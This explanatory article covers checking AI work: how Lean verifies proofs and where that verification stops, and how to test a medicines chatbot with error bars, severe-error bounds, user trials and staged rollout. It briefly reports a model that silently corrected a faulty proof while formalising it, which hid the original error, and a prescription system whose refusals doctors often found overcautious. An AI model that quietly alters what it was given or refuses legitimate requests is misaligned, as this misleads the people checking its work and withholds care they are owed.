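This time, wrong solutions could score below zero, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they were unsure. Siege declined five questions, but only three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten questions and got seven right. Declining did not make Siege's remaining answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, although ten questions are too few to prove much.

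### How a proof checker works

A proof checker verifies each step of a proof in place of a referee. It relies on a definition of proof that the mathematician David Hilbert gave about a century ago. Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that, under this definition, a proof is a list of statements. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B".

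Suppose one line of a proof is "*n* is divisible by 4" and another is "if *n* is divisible by 4, then *n* is even". A later line can then be "*n* is even". A program can verify this step without using any facts about numbers, because it only has to check that the first line matches the "if" part of the second and that the new line matches the "then" part.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core checks every step, however long or strange the proof is. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, shows a half-finished Lean proof that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. Lean has underlined one step in red, where the writer tries to show that the top and bottom of the fraction have no common factor. That is true of a fraction in lowest terms, but Lean rejected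 the reason the writer gave for it, which a human referee might have let pass.

A writer can skip a step in Lean by typing the keyword "sorry", but anyone can check whether a finished proof contains one.

Writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI systems can now do much of this work.

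### Trusting a system and verifying an answer

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations could "blow up", meaning that an initially smooth flow would reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

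Mathematicians didn't need to know how often those agents were wrong. Current systems fail at most problems of this kind. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 open problems to settle in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. A medical chatbot that was right 3% of the time would be useless, because a patient couldn't tell which answers were right. Failed attempts in Lean cost money but don't mislead anyone, because Lean rejects invalid proofs.

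If most of the proofs are wrong, a human referee can't give the same protection as a computer checker. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs and 10 are right. A referee who accepts every right proof and only 2% of the wrong ones will accept those 10 and about 20 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted proofs will be wrong. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof will pass only the 10. The checker also doesn't have to be better at mathematics than the system it checks, so it avoids the problem that sandwiching has once models surpass the experts.

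Friedman points out that believing a result because Lean verified it is still "basically an appeal to authority". This is true for nearly everyone, including most mathematicians. But the authority is a program that gives the same output no matter who runs it or who wrote the proof. The reader also has to trust whoever wrote down what the proof was supposed to show.

### What people still have to check

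Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what the mathematicians intended. For example, someone might want to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If their definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof would be trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept this proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproven.

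Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, though this usually takes far less time than reading the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the solutions came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the release's proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

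The wording matters for Navier–Stokes too. OpenAI's theorem includes an outside force, which the official prize problem allows. Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, in November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without any force. These are different theorems, both proved, although a headline could describe either as "fluid equations can blow up".

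A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written explanation that comes with it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The original proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so checking it in Lean would not have revealed the error in the original.

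Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version uses five, which is a weaker claim. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't say that the written proof is wrong, but they think the paper's own argument needs ordinary peer review.

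Some proofs come with no written explanation. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, only as Lean code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day, but that it would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that this one doesn't. The lack of insight is a serious loss for mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true, but not for someone who only needs to know that it is true.

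Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result matters. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer to the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because they already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do.

### From a checked proof to a decision

Even when a result clearly matters, people may need experts to tell them what to do about it. Suppose an AI system finds a faster way to break a widely used kind of encryption, and Lean verifies the proof. Banks and governments would want to know whether they have to replace the encryption, and they might not be able to tell from the proof alone.

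The theorem might show only that the number of steps grows more slowly than before as the mathematical problem behind the encryption gets larger. Whether the attack is practical depends on how many steps it needs at the sizes people use. Suppose, using invented formulas, that the old attack takes 2^(0.1*n*) steps on a problem of size *n* and the new one takes *n*^(log₂ *n*). At a size of 4,096, the old attack needs about 2^410 steps and the new one only 2^144, a huge improvement in theory. At 1,024, each needs about 2^100 steps, far too many to carry out, so the new attack makes no difference at that size.

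Cryptographers would also have to work out whether the problem in the theorem is the one that the encryption in use relies on.

They wouldn't need to recheck the algebra line by line. But their advice would depend on how much the attack is likely to improve and how risky it would be to wait, and Lean can't verify either.

### What a program could check in medical or legal advice

Some parts of medical and legal advice are as mechanical as a step in a proof, so a developer could have a program check them before the user sees the answer.

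| Part of the answer | A program could check | A person would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of a medicine | The arithmetic and the published maximum | Whether this patient should take it |
| Drug interactions | Whether two named drugs are on a list of dangerous pairs | Whether the user has mentioned everything they take |
| Legal citation | Whether the case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the argument |
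| Deadline | Which date falls 30 days after a given day | Which event starts the 30 days |

These checks would prevent real harm, including by catching most of the invented cases that have embarrassed lawyers. But each can confirm an answer to the wrong question, just as Lean can verify a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a child needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight. A parent types that the child weighs 40, meaning pounds, and the chatbot assumes kilograms. It recommends 600 mg, and a program confirms that 15 × 40 = 600 and that this is a normal dose for a 40 kg child. The child actually weighs about 18 kg and should have about 270 mg.

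Omissions are even harder to check. Lean catches a missing step because the writer has to state the conclusion in advance, and a proof with a gap doesn't establish it. Medical advice has no conclusion fixed in advance, so a program could find a missing warning only if doctors had already listed what the answer to that patient should contain, as they did for NOHARM's 100 cases.

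## How to test a model in one domain

A program can check only parts of medical or legal advice, so testing the rest takes experts, ordinary users and many questions. Suppose a health service wants to know whether the public can rely on a particular chatbot for advice about medicines.

Published studies cover only parts of such a test. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review, found five studies that directly assessed the accuracy of AI answers and five more that assessed both accuracy and completeness. Some of the models tested, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Google Bard, are long out of date.

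### Define the users and the harm

The tester should first record the product, its version and settings, and who will use it. Here the users are British adults with no clinical training who take at least one medicine regularly and ask questions on their phones.

A severe error is an answer that could put someone in hospital or kill them if they followed it. Suppose a woman with a sore knee asks whether she can take ibuprofen. She also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, but doesn't think to mention it, and the two together can cause serious bleeding. Giving her the normal dose without asking what else she takes would be a severe error.

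The tester also has to set the pass marks before seeing any results. In this example, the chatbot must make fewer than one severe error in 1,000 answers, and people who use it must make safe decisions at least as often as people who use their normal sources. The 1 in 1,000 limit is a judgement, and it would be easier to defend if the tester knew how often pharmacists make severe errors on the same questions.

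The test should also have a pass mark for usefulness, because a chatbot that told everyone to ask a pharmacist would make almost no severe errors.

### Collect real questions and add dangerous ones

The best test questions are ones lay people have already asked, for example on a pharmacy helpline or in chats they have agreed to share. Researchers often use other sources. The 70 real questions in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* came from healthcare professionals who had contacted a hospital's drug information centre. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications* used prompts that experts had requested about three medicines, and its researchers acknowledge that patients might ask differently.

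A list of topics helps to show which ones a sample of questions has missed. *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* divides questions about taking medicines into ten kinds, including dosage, interactions, storage, side effects and use by groups with special needs. It has only two questions of each kind, which is too few to show that a chatbot is weak on a particular kind.

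A test with more questions gives a more precise score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* separate questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 90% accuracy on 100 questions, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 90% plus or minus about six points. With 1,000 questions, the margin is just under two points. Developers still usually leave these margins out, according to *evalci* (2026), although a two-point gap between two models is often noise even on a test with a few thousand questions.

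A random sample of real questions will contain few of the ones that matter most. Suppose 2% of real questions are dangerous, and the chatbot makes a severe error on 5% of those and on 0.1% of the rest (invented figures). About half of its severe errors would come from the dangerous 2%. But a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 dangerous questions, and the chatbot would probably make at most one severe error on them.

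The tester should add a second set of only dangerous questions. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a database of 6,725 contraindications (reasons why a particular patient shouldn't take a medicine) and 28,781 drug interactions. The tester could pick entries from a database like this and ask lay people to write the question that someone in each situation might send.

The tester should report the two sets separately, because a combined error rate would depend on how many dangerous questions the tester chose to add. For this reason, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate could be either 52% or 17%.

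### Let the experts disagree

At least three experts should each write down what a safe answer to each question must include and must leave out, without talking to each other or seeing the chatbot's answer. For medicines, community pharmacists are a good choice because they answer the public's questions every day.

When experts disagree on some questions, it is better to report the chatbot's results on those questions separately than to drop them, since they are probably among the hardest. Suppose experts agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, and the chatbot gives an acceptable answer to 760 of those (95%). On the other 200, it matches the majority view 140 times (70%). Its score is 90% on all the questions, but dropping the disputed ones would raise it to 95%. It would also help to have another pharmacist take the same test. If that pharmacist matched the majority on 72% of the disputed questions,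 the chatbot's 70% would look respectable.

The choice of experts affects the scores. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI triage tools on 40 emergency cases. Two critical care clinicians independently scored every answer from 1 to 6 on 13 qualities. They gave identical scores 68% of the time for one tool and 49% for the other, and settled the few large disagreements by discussion. Two emergency physicians later reviewed the answers and gave both tools lower average scores, even though they could see the first pair's scores.

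Lay people can't replace the experts as graders. Heerschap and colleagues had two non-clinicians score how well the tools communicated, and their scores barely correlated with the clinicians' (0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other). An LLM grader did little better, with an average correlation of about 0.19. Correlations tend to be low when nearly all the scores are high, as the clinicians' were for one tool, so the graders may have agreed more than these figures suggest. A tester could still use an LLM grader to sort answers, but only after checking that it catches nearly all the severe errors experts find.

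### Reword the questions and repeat them

Next, the tester picks 300 of the questions at random, gets five wordings of each from different lay people, and sends each wording to the chatbot four times, for 20 answers per question. Some wordings should leave out a fact, as the woman with the sore knee did. The repeats show whether the chatbot's errors are like those of Fixed, which a user won't discover by asking again, or like those of Scattered, which a user often will.

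A tool can give consistent answers that are often wrong. Heerschap and colleagues ran each of their 40 cases 20 times. The tool that added fixed rules to a language model chose the same urgency level for a given case every time, while the tool without the rules gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. But in a separate test on 10,030 cases, the tool with the rules rated the urgency too low in 29.8% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the tool without them.

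The 300 questions now have 6,000 answers, but these are worth far less than answers to 6,000 different questions. If a chatbot has missed the danger of ibuprofen with warfarin once, it will probably miss it again, so the second miss adds little information. Survey statisticians handle this with a number called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

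Here *m* is the number of answers per question, and *r* is how similar answers to the same question are, from 0 (no more similar than answers to different questions) to 1 (always the same result). Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

In the ChatGPT Health study, 64 responses came from four emergency vignettes, so *m* was 16. If *r* was 0.8, the design effect was 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, and the 64 responses carried as much information as about five independent ones (64/13 = 4.9). With the same *r*, the 6,000 answers about medicines would have a design effect of 16.2 and carry as much information as about 370 independent answers.

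Miller found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the true margin of error was three times the one he got by treating every question as separate. He recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the margin from those averages.

Repeating questions makes a score somewhat more precise, but each extra repeat soon adds little. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100%, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

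### Count severe errors separately

A model can score well on average and still give some patients dangerous advice. *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* found high median scores for both accuracy and safety, yet 9% of the answers had critical omissions, such as no warning about a medicine with known risks in pregnancy. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, two chatbots gave patients mostly accurate information about cancer drugs, but a typical answer contained only 61% of the relevant information for one chatbot and 74% for the other. The chatbots' answers about precautions were their most accurate but least complete.

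The experts should mark every severe error, including omissions, and the tester should report the number of severe errors alongside the average score, without deducting it from that score. The tester should also count "I don't know" answers separately, since a penalty for wrong answers works only if declining to answer loses fewer points.

Showing that severe errors are rare takes many more questions than measuring accuracy. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no severe errors, which is about 3/*n* when the rate is small. Finding no severe errors in 100 answers therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3%, and it takes about 3,000 answers without one to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

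If the chatbot makes a severe error during the test, the tester needs more questions to support the same claim:

| Severe errors found | Upper 95% bound | Answers needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance, because anyone who keeps adding questions until the chatbot passes will eventually pass some bad chatbots. A rule that allows no severe errors also fails some good ones. A chatbot with a true severe error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, would still have a 26% chance of failing a 3,000-question test. With 4,700 questions and one severe error allowed, its chance of failing drops to about 8%.

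Each answer has to be to a different question. The 6,000 answers to 300 questions carry only about as much information as 370 independent answers, so even if none contained an error, they would show only that the error rate was below about 0.8%.

The random sample has to be large even if the model makes no severe errors on the dangerous set. If 300 dangerous questions produce no severe errors, the rate on such questions is probably below 1%. If they make up 2% of what people really ask, they would cause a severe error in fewer than 1 in 5,000 answers overall. But this limits the overall rate only if the other 98% of questions are harmless, and somebody has to decide which ones those are. They could misjudge a question like "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?", which looks harmless unless they know that the person asking takes warfarin.

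### Test people against their usual sources

People can make bad decisions even when a chatbot gives good answers. In the Oxford trial, chatbots named the right condition but users didn't. The tester should therefore randomly assign lay people to use either the chatbot or whatever they would normally use, such as the leaflet in the box, a search engine or a call to a pharmacist.

Each participant could get photographs of the medicines in an invented patient's cupboard and a problem to solve, such as the sore knee. They would have to notice the warfarin themselves instead of seeing it listed in a written case. The tester would then record whether they make an unsafe decision, such as taking the ibuprofen, or a safe one, such as asking a pharmacist first.

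If 80% of people make a safe decision with their usual sources, the trial needs about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 85%. At the Oxford researchers' rate of £2.25 each, paying 1,800 people would cost £4,050. The trial also needs many different cases, because a result based on only ten may not apply to others. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups of related answers for calculations that correct for how answers are related. Answers about the same case form one such group, so 50 different cases would be a sensible start.

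A trial of this size can't measure rare severe errors, and it may not show what people do when the chatbot is wrong. If 2% of answers are wrong and 900 people each ask about two problems, they will see only about 36 wrong answers in total. The researchers could add a group whose chatbot is set up to give some bad advice, and measure how often people reject it. This is acceptable with invented patients as long as the researchers correct the advice before participants leave.

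### Release it gradually, with someone watching

After those tests, the health service still won't know how well the chatbot works with real patients, who may be ill or frightened. The service can find out by starting with a few patients while a professional watches.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a research chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models, at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE asked 100 patients about their symptoms by text up to five days before their urgent care appointments, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

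A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. Seven doctors took turns, and each had instructions to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chatbot
- anything in the conversation that could lead to clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The doctor talked to the patient straight after the chat and corrected any mistakes. After the first ten patients, the researchers read every transcript before recruiting more.

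The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they made remarks to three patients. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, and the diagnosis was AMIE's first choice for 55. Doctors who rated the plans without knowing their source found AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE's confidence didn't predict whether it was right.

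By the 3/*n* rule, 100 conversations without a stop are compatible with a stop being needed in up to 3% of such conversations. The patients were also at lower risk than average, because the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. They knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Google's parent company funded the study. These limits are acceptable in a first stage, since its purpose was to find out whether a larger trial would be safe.

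Utah is using stages to test an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For later patients, doctors check decisions only afterwards. Healthesystems describes a second phase in which doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they will check 10% of cases.

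Suppose ten of 10,000 renewals are dangerous. Doctors who review every decision could catch all ten, though perhaps too late for some patients. A random 10% sample would include only one dangerous renewal on average, and none about 35% of the time.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, or 97% if approval by either of two doctors is enough. Doctors thought 31% of the refusals were too cautious. These doctors worked with Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. The state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase is harmed, the true rate of serious harm could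 be as high as 1.2%.

The health service could use the same stages for its medicines chatbot. A pharmacist would watch the first few hundred conversations live, then switch to reading transcripts the same day, and move to random samples only after enough conversations without problems to justify it.

### Who should run the test, and who would pay

The developer has the money and the access to test the model, but also a reason to choose easy questions and publish only good results. So an outside body, such as a university or a public agency, should choose the questions, register the pass marks in advance and publish the result whatever it is. The developer can run the cheaper parts of the test while it is improving the model.

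The outside body should also keep most of the questions private, as NOHARM did. This is hard because the body has to send the questions to the company's servers to get answers. It therefore needs an agreement that the company won't store the questions, and it should still replace some of them each time it runs the test.

Experts' time would be the main cost. Suppose experts charge $100 an hour (this rate and the times below are invented). If three experts each spend ten minutes per question setting the standard for 3,000 questions, that takes 1,500 hours and costs $150,000. If two experts then each spend five minutes marking each answer, that adds 500 hours and $50,000. The total is $200,000, not counting the repeats, the user trial and the live supervision. That is a lot for a university department, but little for a company whose chatbot answers millions of health questions a week.

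No US regulator appears to require such a test for chatbots that answer the public's questions. In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. The paper may also not apply to a general chatbot whose developer doesn't market it for medical use.

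The ideas in the paper are close to the test described here, though. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the FDA is considering benchmarks followed by "clinical confirmation", which could mean trials with patients or a trial run in which the system's answers don't affect care. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, and it asked the public how large the samples should be. It had received hundreds of comments by November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

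Utah requires evidence as a condition of waiving its rules. Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its system approved and refused and how often doctors agreed, and the state can end the agreement at any time. In April, the state's medical licensing board still called for the pilot to be suspended immediately, and complained that it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live.

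### When the model changes

The most serious practical objection is that the result may be out of date before anyone can use it. Developers replace their models every few months, and a test with thousands of questions and a user trial could easily take that long. Even the AMIE study switched models partway through, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the system had become slow after 50 conversations. The researchers expected little loss of quality, but with only 50 patients on each model, the study could have detected only a large loss.

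Retesting is much cheaper than the original test because the questions and the experts' standards already exist. In the example above, marking a repeat would cost $50,000, compared with $200,000 for the whole original test. Replacing used questions and updating the standards when medical guidance changes would add to that.

Using the same questions also makes it easier to detect a change. Suppose the old version gets 450 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 435, a drop of three percentage points. If the tester treats these as two unrelated scores, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so the drop could be chance. But suppose the tester compares the answers question by question and finds that the new version got 25 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 10 right that the old one got wrong. The margin of error is then about 2.3 points, so the drop is probably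 real. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions.

The health service doesn't have to repeat the full test for each update. It could run the dangerous questions and a few hundred ordinary ones on the day a new version appears, then run the full test if the results get worse or if the developer has changed how the chatbot talks to users. The quick test would catch a large decline but not a small one. If the rate of severe errors on 300 dangerous questions rose from 1% to 5%, the expected number of errors would rise from three to 15, which is hard to miss. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would add only one or two errors, which could easily be chance.

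A health service with enough bargaining power could instead require the developer to keep the tested version available until the next one passes. Patients would sometimes have an older model than the best on the market, but its error rate would be known. The service would have to weigh that advantage against the errors a newer model might avoid, which it can't estimate without testing the newer model too.
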